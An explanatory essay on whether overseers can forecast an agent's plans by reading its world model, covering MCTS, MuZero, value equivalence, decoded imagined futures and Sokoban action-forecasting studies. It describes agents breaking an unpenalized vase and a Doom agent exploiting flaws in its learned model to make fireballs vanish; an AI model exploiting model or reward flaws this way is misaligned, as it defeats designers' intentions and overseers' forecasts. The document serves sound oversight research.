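# Reading an Agent's World Model to Anticipate Its Plans

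## What a world model is, and what else is needed to forecast a plan

A world model is whatever an artificial agent uses to predict the result of taking a given action in a given situation. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess. Other agents learn theirs by recording what happened after each action they took. Many agents try out actions in such a model before taking them, so a supervisor might be able to read the model, work out what the agent is about to do, and step in before it does any harm. A readable world model is not enough for this, although some safety proposals assume it is, because what an agent does also depends on what it is trying to achieve and how thoroughly it searches, and a world model contains neither.

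People use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics among the things called world models. The useful sense for anticipating an agent's plans is narrower. In that sense, a world model takes in a situation and a possible action and predicts what comes next.

### The basic terms

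Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A *state* is the complete situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands and which doors are open. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *transition function*, usually written p(s′ | s, a), gives the next state for each state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. The agent's world model approximates this function, which is part of the environment. The *reward* is the number that scores each step. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from its task and what it has seen so far.

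A *planner* is a procedure that uses the world model to compare possible sequences of actions and pick one. Each sequence it considers is a *plan*. A *rollout* is one imagined run of the model, action by action, from the present state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a run in the real environment. This distinction is useful because a bad model is one whose rollouts differ from the trajectories that the same actions produce.

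An overseer, the person or program that tries to foresee the agent's actions and stop them if necessary, faces two complications. First, planners usually carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result, and plan again, so a plan the overseer reads now may be replaced a second later. Second, some agents don't plan when they act. Zhu explains that a designer can train a policy inside the world model and then let the policy choose actions directly. An overseer that reads such an agent's world model learns about its training but won't find a plan there.

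### One map, two routes

Take a delivery robot in an office. It earns 10 for handing over a parcel and pays 1 for every step. The short route to the recipient takes 4 steps but runs past a vase, and the robot has a 10% chance of breaking it, which costs the robot some amount c. The long route takes 7 steps and passes nothing fragile. On average the routes are worth:

- short: 10 − 4 − 0.1c = 6 − 0.1c
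- long: 10 − 7 = 3

The two are equal at c = 30. Below that the robot should take the short route, and above it the long one.

Suppose an overseer has a perfect copy of the robot's map, with every corridor, every distance and the 10% chance of an accident. The overseer can narrow the forecast to two routes and work out that the robot's choice depends on whether c is above or below 30. But c is part of the reward and isn't on the map, so the overseer can't tell which route the robot will take. Someone who is 70% sure that c exceeds 30 should be 70% sure that the robot will take the long route, and studying the map for longer won't change that.

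In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and expected it to knock over a vase in its path. In the terms above, its designer has left c at zero. Later experiments simulated the room and changed only the agent's goal. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) tests four agents in a room with a vase on the way to the target location. The agent with only the stated reward walks over the vase and breaks it. Two agents that are penalized for side effects go round it. The fourth tries to infer a person's preferences from how she left the room. It also breaks the vase, because the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the ordinary agent likewise breaks the vase,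 and agents with an added reward term spare it.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative. One model can therefore serve many planners. Oh counts this as a main attraction, since a designer can give the agent a new task without teaching it again how the world works. But the model is reusable because it contains no goal, which is a problem for an overseer, who still needs the goal to forecast the agent's plans. Amodei and colleagues suggested training agents for "goal transparency", so that an observer could easily infer an agent's goal from its actions. That would supply c, but from the agent's actions rather than its world model.

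### How the planner searches

With two routes a planner can simply work out both. In most problems the number of possible sequences explodes, and the planner has to choose which futures to look at. A common method is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The root of the tree is the present state, each branch is an action, and each further node is a state that the action leads to. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a typical search runs for 1,000 to 10,000 iterations, each of which starts again from the root and adds a node. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the four steps of an iteration:

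1. Select: walk down the existing tree, picking a branch at each node, until some action there is still untried.
2. Expand: add a node for one untried action.
3. Evaluate: play on from the new node, often with random moves, and note the result. (Many newer systems ask a neural network for an estimate instead.)
4. Back up: pass the result back along the path to the root, updating the visit count and the average result at each node.

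The selection rule has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the search has hardly tried. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard one, which picks the action with the highest value of

Q + k √(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

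With c = 50 and k = 10, the delivery robot's search first adds a node for the short route and plays it out. The vase survives and the result is 6. The second iteration adds the long route, with a result of 3. Both branches now have one visit and the same exploration bonus, so the third iteration follows the short route again, which has the higher average. It adds a node one step further along, and this time the vase breaks. The result is 6 − 50 = −44, and the short route's average falls to −19. On the fourth iteration the short route scores about −11.6 and the long one about 13.5, so the search turns to the long route. When the budget runs out, the robot takes the branch with the most visits. Some versions take the branch with the best average instead. Others draw at random, with better actions more likely, so even a perfect forecaster can give only probabilities.

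The broken vase on the third iteration was luck. With c = 50, the long route is better, averaging 3 against 1 for the short route. But suppose the search stops after about fifteen iterations and no vase has broken. Roughly ten of those iterations will have tried the short route and scored 6 each time, so the robot takes it. The chance of ten runs without an accident is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. So an overseer who has the right map and knows c can still predict the wrong route, because the robot's search was too small to show that the long route is better. A few thousand iterations would nearly always be enough to show this.

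How far ahead the planner looks also matters. Suppose the robot looks only 4 steps ahead. The long route delivers the parcel at step 7, so the robot counts four steps of penalties and no delivery. If waiting carries no penalty, the robot will do the following:

| Cost of the vase, c | Worth of short route | Worth of long route | Choice when looking 7 steps ahead | Choice when looking 4 steps ahead |
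|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | short | short |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | short | short |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | long | short |
| 80 | −2 | 3 | long | stays put |

Replanning does not help, because the parcel would come into view only three steps along the long route, and the robot has no reason to take the first of those steps. The table also shows how easily an overseer can misread the robot's behaviour. If the robot looks only four steps ahead, its taking the short route implies only that c is below 60, but someone watching might conclude that c is below 30.

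A plan, then, depends on the model, the goal and the search, and a mistake about any one of them can spoil the forecast.

### What the agent will do, and what will happen

So far the map has been correct. Suppose instead that c is 20 and somebody has moved the vase into the middle of the short corridor, where the robot is certain to hit it. The robot's map still shows a 10% risk, which makes the short route look worth 4 and the other route 3. An overseer who knows the map, c and the planner predicts that the robot will take the short route. The robot does, and it breaks the vase. The overseer's *action forecast*, a prediction of what the agent will do, was right. The *outcome forecast*, a prediction of what will happen in the world as a result, was wrong because the overseer had trusted the same map as the robot. An overseer can also forecast the outcome correctly without forecasting the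 action. In the original office, a far-sighted robot delivers the parcel whichever route it picks, so an overseer who predicts only that the parcel will arrive is right.

Planners are exposed to this because they commonly treat the learned model as if it were the real environment, an approach control engineers call certainty equivalence. Optimising against a flawed model makes the problem worse because it favours plans whose results the model overestimates. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom entirely inside a learned model of the game. In the least random version of that model, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, and the agent survived about 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it lasted 193, slightly worse than moving at random (210). In other runs, the agent found ways of moving that made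 fireballs in the model disappear as they formed. Agents trained in a more random model did much better in the real game. At the best setting, the agent lasted 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) separates the two forecasts more cleanly. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game with ten heroes, then started the real game and the model from the same state and fed both the same recorded actions for every hero. Because the actions were given, any remaining error was in predicting outcomes. The model predicted about the right number of tower falls on the games it was trained on, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. On those games, after 200 ticks of game time, its predictions of hero and tower health were less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The policy's real win rate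 collapsed during training, but none of the quantities Kieto tracked inside the model reflected this. Retraining the model on the policy's newest real games brought the predicted number of tower falls to within 16% of the true number. This suggests to me that good average accuracy isn't enough for an overseer, who needs the world model to be accurate in the situations the agent will reach.

An overseer can at least compare the world model's predictions with what happens. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tested this by abruptly changing a trained agent's simulated environment. The predictions had closely matched measurements until then, and the jump in error showed that something was wrong, but not what. Such an alarm is useful, though in the office example it would go off only after the robot had entered the corridor.

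### What an overseer may have to read

World models come in several forms, some much easier for a reader to interpret than others. A *latent* model represents each situation as a list of numbers inside a neural network, and Zhu cautions that these need not match the true state one to one. An *object-centric* model splits the scene into separate objects with their own properties. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) rates this form as more interpretable but computationally demanding when there are many objects, because the number of pairs that might interact grows with the square of the number of objects. A *symbolic* model lists what must hold before an action and what changes after it, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, consider easier to track and verify than free text. A *code* world model is a program, so an overseer can test it by running it,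 as *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out. A *plain-language* model describes the next state in ordinary sentences, which anyone can read, but Li and colleagues warn that such text does little to guarantee consistency or completeness.

Readability and accuracy are separate, and even both together are not enough to forecast a plan. In the original office, the overseer had a readable, correct map but could not forecast the route without knowing c. When somebody reports having foreseen an agent's behaviour from its world model, it therefore helps to know whether they could read only the model or also the goal and the workings of the search. It also matters what they forecast, because the next action is much easier to predict than the next ten, and predicting an outcome is a different task again. It is also useful to compare their accuracy with that of a simple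 guess, since even a crude one can beat a trained model, as "nothing will change" did in Kieto's game. The forecaster need not be a person. In *DreamTest* (2026), a second learned model predicts a trained agent's actions and whether the agent will fail. Such a model could forecast very well without any human understanding the agent better than before.

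## MuZero: a model good enough for planning but hard to read

The office robot's map was easy to read but contained nothing about the robot's goal. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, has a world model that predicts rewards and so contains part of the goal, but it is a latent model, whose numbers have no built-in meaning. An overseer can see how good a result MuZero predicts for a move, but not which events would produce it.

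MuZero is nonetheless a strong player. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it without giving it the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess). It still matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, and it beat the previous best average score across 57 Atari video games.

### Three networks and a loss

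MuZero consists of three neural networks:

- The *representation* network turns recent boards or screens into a latent state.
- The *dynamics* network takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction* network takes a latent state and returns a probability for each next action and a *value*, an estimate of the total reward still to come.

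The representation and dynamics networks make up the world model. The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, using the predicted value instead of random playouts. To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs the representation network once and the dynamics network three times, without ever producing a picture of the board.

During training, MuZero goes back over short stretches of games it has already played. It encodes the first position, feeds the dynamics network the actions it took in the real game, and compares its predictions with the record at every step. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is

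Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ]

where k runs from 0 to 5 imagined steps and each ℓ measures the mismatch between a recorded quantity and a predicted one. The predicted reward r should match the real reward u. The predicted value v should match z, which is the final result in a board game and, in Atari, the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The predicted action probabilities p should match π, the share of visits that each action received in the real search. A small penalty on large network weights completes the loss.

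No term in this sum compares the latent state with the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Scrambling the numbers in every latent state would leave the loss unchanged, as long as the networks learned to undo the scrambling. Two copies of MuZero could therefore play identically even if no number in one copy's latent state meant the same as the corresponding number in the other's.

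### How the vase can vanish

There is a theory of what such a model can leave out without harming the planner. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, a calculation that many planners repeat over and over. It takes a function v that gives every state a number, and works out a new number for each state s:

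new v(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the action that some policy takes in s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update brings the numbers closer to the policy's true long-run values. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in the set.

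Suppose the office robot makes one delivery after another, the vase stands in the middle of the short corridor, and the designer has left the penalty for breaking it at zero. Each delivery is a single action. The short route gives a reward of 6 and breaks the vase if it is still whole, while the long route gives 3 and leaves the vase alone. The only states are "whole" and "broken". With γ = 0.9, always taking the short route has a value of 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 in both states.

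Now give the robot a false model in which the vase never breaks. Starting from "whole" and taking the short route, the updates are:

| Function v | Update with the true model | Update with the false model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in both states | 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60 | 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60 |
| 1 if whole, 0 if broken | 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 6 | 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 |

The false model gives the right value for both the short route and the long one (30), so the robot plans just as well with it. The designer could even merge the two states and drop the vase from the model. The error shows up only with a function that assigns different values to a whole vase and a broken one. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until at most the true model remains. But a planner that seeks only reward doesn't need a function that depends on the vase's condition.

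A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Grimm and colleagues prove that if some part of the state never affects those values, a model can give that part any behaviour. In the office, this holds for policies that ignore the vase. But a robot that took the short route only while the vase was whole would earn 6 + 0.9 × 30 = 33, while the false model predicts 60. The best policy ignores the vase, so this error doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in these values.

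This is a problem for an overseer, because the model can omit side effects that the designer forgot to penalize. Amodei and colleagues' box-moving robot could plan with a model that omits the vase, and someone who read that model perfectly would find no warning that the robot might break the vase. The theory allows such omissions but doesn't require them. A neural network may well retain facts it doesn't need, so an overseer can only find out what it has kept by inspecting it.

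### Turning latent states into pictures

To inspect MuZero's latent states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a *decoder*, a fourth network that turns a latent state back into a board or a screen. They trained MuZero on two board games, Go on a small 9×9 board and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout (knocking out bricks with a ball), Ms. Pacman and Pong. An extra term in the loss penalized differences between the decoded picture and the real one, for the current position and for the five imagined steps after it. In the Atari games, another term pulled each imagined latent state towards the one that the representation network computed from the real screen.

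These terms shape the latent state as well as the decoder. What Guei and colleagues examined is therefore a MuZero that they had trained to be readable, and an ordinary one may retain less. On the other hand, the readable version played about as well:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
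| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An 89-point Elo lead means winning about five games in eight. This lead is not good evidence that the decoder improved play, because when Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the extra terms, the Go rating moved between 919 and 1,131 with no clear trend. It is safer to conclude that making the model readable did little harm to its play. Guei and colleagues also used much smaller networks than DeepMind did, and 16 to 18 simulations per move in training where the original used 800 in board games and 50 in Atari, so the effect on a full-sized MuZero is still unknown.

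The decoder placed the stones correctly in familiar Go and Gomoku positions. In positions from the start of training, which the finished model no longer encountered, it drew blurry stones that were not there and left out bricks, ghosts and balls in the Atari games. The pictures also got worse the further ahead the model ran. The boards were blurry after 20 imagined steps, though the decoded Go and Gomoku positions stayed roughly accurate even over whole games. The Atari pictures stayed roughly accurate only up to five steps, which is how far the model runs ahead in training.

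The decoder was worst at reconstructing small moving objects. In Breakout it failed to draw the ball even for the current screen, before the model had predicted any future states. Yet the agent scored 359, which is hard to do without keeping track of the ball. The decoder probably omits the ball because it covers only a handful of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error. If so, the latent state may still contain the ball. An object can also appear clearly in the picture but play no part in the choice of move, because MuZero's search doesn't use the decoder.

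### Good moves from a flawed model

To find out why MuZero plays well even though its model drifts so quickly, Guei and colleagues decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. The pictures of legal continuations were accurate, but the tree also contained stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game had ended, and the pictures of these were blurry. In one branch, White completes five in a row after Black has already won. An overseer who looked only at that picture could think White had won, but the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

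The search also averages the value estimates beneath each branch. In Go, some of these were too high and others too low, so averaging cancelled some of the error. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, for example, average to zero. In Pong, the errors tended to go in one direction, so averaging didn't help, but they stayed within a narrow range. Guei and colleagues describe this as planning correcting the model's errors, but it corrects only the value. Someone who wants to know what will happen has to follow one branch at a time, and averaging doesn't make the pictures along that branch more accurate.

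Search can compensate only up to a point. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman play got worse after some thousands of simulations, probably because errors accumulated deep in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that search stopped improving play in Atari at about 100 simulations. They also found that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which means it chose actions directly from its prediction network's probabilities.

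*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), an earlier study by He, Moerland and colleagues, had found part of the explanation. They trained dozens of agents on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the real game. The errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew with each further step, even for actions the agent would usually take. So MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent, although its training encourages this. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

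MuZero mostly avoids such sequences because its search multiplies each action's exploration bonus by the probability from the prediction network. An action with a probability of 1% gets a fiftieth of the bonus of an action with 50% that the search has tried equally often. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the value estimates with random playouts inside the model, planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. The guidance keeps the search on the agent's usual actions, where the model is accurate. The model is therefore least reliable about unusual plans, which an overseer most needs to check. To predict just the next few moves, it may be better to read the record of the search than to look at the pictures, as researchers have done with MuZero in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

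### Can an imagined picture be trusted?

A picture of an imagined future can be wrong because it misrepresents the latent state or because the latent state misrepresents what will happen. To forecast the agent's action, an overseer only needs the picture to match the latent state, since the agent plans with its model even where the model is wrong. To forecast the outcome, the overseer also needs the latent state to match what will happen. Tests published in 2026 mostly compare imagined futures with real ones, so they are mainly relevant to outcome forecasts.

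Several of them examine DreamerV3, an agent that learns a latent model and trains its policy on rollouts inside it. Two common points of comparison are DIAMOND, which generates each new screen by diffusion, the method behind many image generators, and STORM, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained these and two further agents, froze their world models, and then trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

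| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In all five models, the ball vanished, moved wrongly or bounced off the paddle in impossible ways. The original agents probably did well despite this because they kept returning to the real game during training, where a policy that relied on a false bounce would fail. The new policies had no such check. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent's imagined games look like real ones.

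The ball in Breakout is a problem here as well. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic ball detector on imagined Breakout screens and found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's 1,992. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run, and the detector may have missed faint balls. Still, anyone trying to predict DreamerV3's game from these screens would have to do it without the ball, which decides the game.

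Unfamiliar situations are again the main danger. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model of the newer Dreamer 4 type, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks. Its predicted video looked convincing even when it was wrong. Given a new maze, the model could put the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with walls from a training maze. In other cases, the video hardly depended on what the agent did. Over longer runs, it showed impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. On ten new tasks, the model's predictions were far worse than repeating the last frame, by 12 decibels on a standard measure of picture quality. After further training that included 50 games per new task played by humans, they were about 4 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

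Such errors can often be detected. Hansen and Wang decode a predicted latent state into a picture, encode the picture again, and measure how far the result is from the original state. They also measure how much a prediction shifts while the model is generating it, and how much it varies with the random seed. On new recordings of tasks the model had trained on, each of these signals correlated at about 0.80 with the real error. *MEND* (2026) describes a way to find the part of the scene where a prediction has gone wrong, which is possible because errors become more concentrated as they grow. An overseer could use such signals to decide which pictures to distrust.

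Relying on them would be unwise where the agent does something new. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested a related warning sign, disagreement among five separately trained models. This disagreement correlated fairly well with the models' error when the agent's usual policy chose the actions (0.68), but not when the actions were random (0.03).

Vakalis's main test examines how well a world model predicts the difference an action makes, which is what an overseer most needs from it. Using Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Vakalis applied different motor commands from the same starting point in the simulator and in the learned model, then compared their effects on the robot's speed five steps later. Vakalis first checked that a probe could read the current speed from the latent state and detect the real effect of the commands in images from the simulator.

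Three versions of a model called LeWorldModel passed both checks but predicted the effects of actions badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no effect, their predictions scored between −3.4 and −6.3. The probe itself scored only 0.13 to 0.20 on the real images, so high scores were not expected, but the models scored far lower than that. A cruder test would have missed the problem, because the latent state as a whole changed in nearly the right direction and the error was in the small part of the change that concerned speed. Five models of another design, PreJEPA, did not fail in this way, though the effects they predicted were much too weak. So a model can contain a correct, readable account of the present and still be wrong about what an action will change, though the size of the error varies from model to model.

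Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee good performance either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, another planning agent, on the same robot. All five had small errors in predicting reward, but the worse a version predicted the robot's movements, the less reward it tended to earn. The largest was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting movement, and its performance collapsed. This is only one task and one family of models, but it suggests that the freedom value equivalence allows in theory can hurt performance in practice, because a model may predict rewards well on its data and still be wrong about movements that matter once the agent starts to plan.

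DreamerV3 computes probabilities for a set of possible codes for the current image, then draws one code at random to continue from. Vakalis could read the fact of interest from the probabilities, but not from the drawn code or the network's running memory. Vakalis did not test whether DreamerV3 then imagines the right effects of an action.

An overseer who spots an error in a model's imagined future could try correcting it and reading on. Yao and colleagues tested this with DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM in three tasks. At one imagined step, they replaced part of the network's internal activity with what the real image would have produced, then let the model continue on its own. Later predictions improved in all nine combinations of model and task, but in five of them the benefit shrank over time. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the correction raised the accuracy of STORM's imagined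 terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was down to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. That example was unusually favourable, since across all the CoinRun test levels STORM gained an average of about 6 percentage points at the corrected step and about 3 over the next eight. The method also needs the real image, which isn't available for a future that hasn't happened. Ten methods that estimated the correction without it gave small and inconsistent gains. Models written as code also contain errors, but a person can find the faulty line and fix it permanently.

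## Forecasting a Sokoban agent's next five moves

An overseer who distrusts MuZero's imagined pictures can still read the list of moves that its search favours. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a neural network to forecast an agent's next five moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. With access to MuZero's plan, the network got all five right 87% of the time, against 40% without it. The researchers also forecast moves by running the agent inside a learned copy of the game and watching what it did. This worked even better when the copy was accurate, though they tested it on different agents.

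### The game and the players

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a small grid of walls and floor, and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) say this is why the game requires long-term planning. It also makes the game a reasonable test for oversight, because a warning about a losing push is only useful before the agent makes it.

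Chung and colleagues compared four agents, which differ in how much planning they do:

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the forecasting network could read |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Monte Carlo tree search in a learned world model | the most visited rollout |
| Thinker | a way of searching that it learned for itself, also in a learned world model | all its rollouts |
| DRC | a network with memory and no separate world model, which behaves as if it plans | the network's hidden activity |
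| IMPALA | a network that reacts to the board and shows no sign of planning | the activity of its last convolutional layer |

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) gives an agent a learned world model, which the agent learns to use by trial and error. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each step, it picks a move to try in the model and decides whether to jump back to the real position, which it must do after at most five steps. Nineteen steps are enough for about four full-length rollouts. In one position, the agent imagined four rollouts that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves, probably because that rollout had a high predicted return.

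An overseer watching at that moment would have had four candidate plans and a score for each. Predicting which one Thinker will follow is harder than with MuZero, because Thinker learned its rule for choosing instead of using one written by a programmer. It considers both the returns of its rollouts and how often it has tried each move. It also learned to abandon a rollout when it reached a position it could not undo, so some of its rollouts are mistakes it has already rejected. An overseer who treated every imagined push as an intention would raise many false alarms.

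### Two ways to make the forecast

Chung and colleagues trained each agent for 25 million steps, froze it and recorded its play. The forecasting network then learned from up to 50,000 recorded transitions, and they tested it on levels it had not seen. It always received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen. From these it had to estimate

P(next five moves | board, current move)

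A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. With four directions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a network that forecasts correctly 40% of the time from the board alone has already learned a good deal about how the agent behaves.

One method adds the agent's inner computation, listed in the table, to the input. This is a plan for MuZero and Thinker, and raw network activations for the other two agents.

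The other method, simulation, requires a copy of the agent and a world model of the game that is separate from anything the agent uses. The copy chooses a move from the current board, the model predicts the next board, and the cycle repeats. The forecasting network receives the resulting runs as extra input. In their slides on the study, Chung, Niekum and Krueger compare reading plans to measuring an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in a "matrix-like" environment to see what it does. Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the agent. If the model is perfect, the share of simulated runs in which an event happens approaches the event's true probability as the number of runs grows. This also works for an agent that chooses partly at random. If it turns left in seven of ten runs, the forecast for a left turn is roughly 70%.

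Chung and colleagues' second task was to forecast whether the agent would step on a marked blue tile within five moves. The tile carried no reward, so the agents had no reason to seek or avoid it. It stands in for the vase in the office, which only the overseer cares about.

They scored this task by F1, a measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores correct forecasts that nothing will happen:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

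Suppose the agent steps on the tile in 10 cases out of 100. A network that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0 because it identifies none of those 10 cases. A network that predicts "yes" ten times, eight of them correctly, has two false alarms and two misses, so its F1 is 16/20 = 0.8. Someone watching for rare accidents needs a measure like F1, because accuracy would make a network that always predicts "no" look good.

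### What a plan adds

The rise from 40% to 87% is large. If the five moves were independent, it would correspond to accuracy on each move rising from 83% to 97%. The hidden activity of the agents without explicit plans was much less useful. It improved forecasts of DRC's moves moderately and of IMPALA's only slightly, which is consistent with how much each agent plans. IMPALA's last layer feeds its choice of the current move, and the forecasting network was already given that move.

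MuZero's plan is also in a convenient form, because it is a list of moves and the forecasting network has to predict a list of moves. The network mainly has to learn when MuZero will depart from its plan. DRC's hidden activity might contain the same list in a form that 50,000 examples are too few to decode, and later work suggests that it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports plans inside DRC that mostly form connected paths across the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues found parts of the hidden state that predict its movements ten or more steps ahead. The modest gain for DRC is therefore more likely to mean that its hidden activity is hard to decode than that it contains little information about future moves.

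The gap was wider for the marked tile. Plans helped a great deal with MuZero and Thinker, while hidden activity did not help at all with DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent likely ignores a tile that doesn't affect its reward, so its activity contains no information about it. This is plausible but may be incomplete. The forecasting network could see the tile on the board, so if it had been able to decode DRC's intended route, it could have checked whether the route crossed the tile, even if DRC had never noticed the tile. The network probably couldn't decode the route well and also found no ready-made answer in DRC's activity. An explicit plan already contains the route, so the network doesn't have to decode it.

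The imagined boards might not show the tile, since a value-equivalent model could omit it just as it could omit the vase. Chung and colleagues avoided this by adding a loss for the squared difference between predicted and real states, which pushes the model to represent everything visible. Their result on the tile thus applies to planners trained with such a loss, which DeepMind did not use in the original MuZero.

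In Sokoban, at least, the precaution doesn't seem to hurt performance. In the earlier *Thinker* paper, Chung and colleagues compared several world models and found that agents did clearly worse when the model didn't have to predict the board at all. A loss that weighted every pixel equally worked almost as well as one that focused on features useful for choosing moves. They warn that this may not hold for games like Breakout, where most pixels are irrelevant.

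### Why plans still mislead

Even with access to MuZero's plan, the forecast was wrong about one time in eight. One cause is that the agent replans before each move. The later moves in a plan are also less settled than the first. If a search runs for 100 iterations and 60% of the visits at each node go to the most-visited branch, the first move in the plan gets 60 visits and the fifth gets about 8. A few more iterations could change the fifth move, and the search will run many more before the agent reaches it.

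Accuracy would presumably fall further over longer horizons, which Chung and colleagues did not test. Even if each move stayed about 97% predictable, the chance of getting the next twenty right would be about 57%. The average also counts a step along an empty corridor the same as a push that makes the level unsolvable. An overseer would want to know how often the forecast is right just before an irreversible push, which the overall figure of 87% doesn't measure.

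Research on chess networks suggests other ways a plan can mislead an overseer. These studies examine the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without tree search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process board states up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play at once. A probe (a small classifier that reads one fact from a network's activity) might therefore recover a line that the network is considering but will not play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override the result of its look-ahead, so an overseer could find a real plan that the network does not follow.

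A designer can remove part of this uncertainty by making the agent stick to its plan. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) imagines the coming frames in Sokoban and other games, picks a sequence of K actions and carries it out as planned. An overseer who reads the sequence knows the next K actions without forecasting them, but the agent can't respond to anything that happens while it carries them out. With K = 1, the agent looks at the real game after every action, so the overseer has to forecast every action after the next one.

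### When simulation does better

With an accurate world model, simulated runs of DRC and IMPALA predicted those agents' moves and tile visits well, and better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans predicted theirs. This makes sense because a simulation also reproduces the agent's later decisions. MuZero's plan gives its current choice of move for four steps ahead, while a simulated DRC makes that choice after reaching the board at that point. As long as the board is right, the choice comes from the same network that will make the real one.

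Sokoban suits this kind of forecasting because the whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and the rules are simple. Thinker's model predicted Sokoban frames almost perfectly. The slides record a conjecture that reading the agent's inner state would work better than using its world model unless the world model was very close to the real environment, and in the ordinary game it was close.

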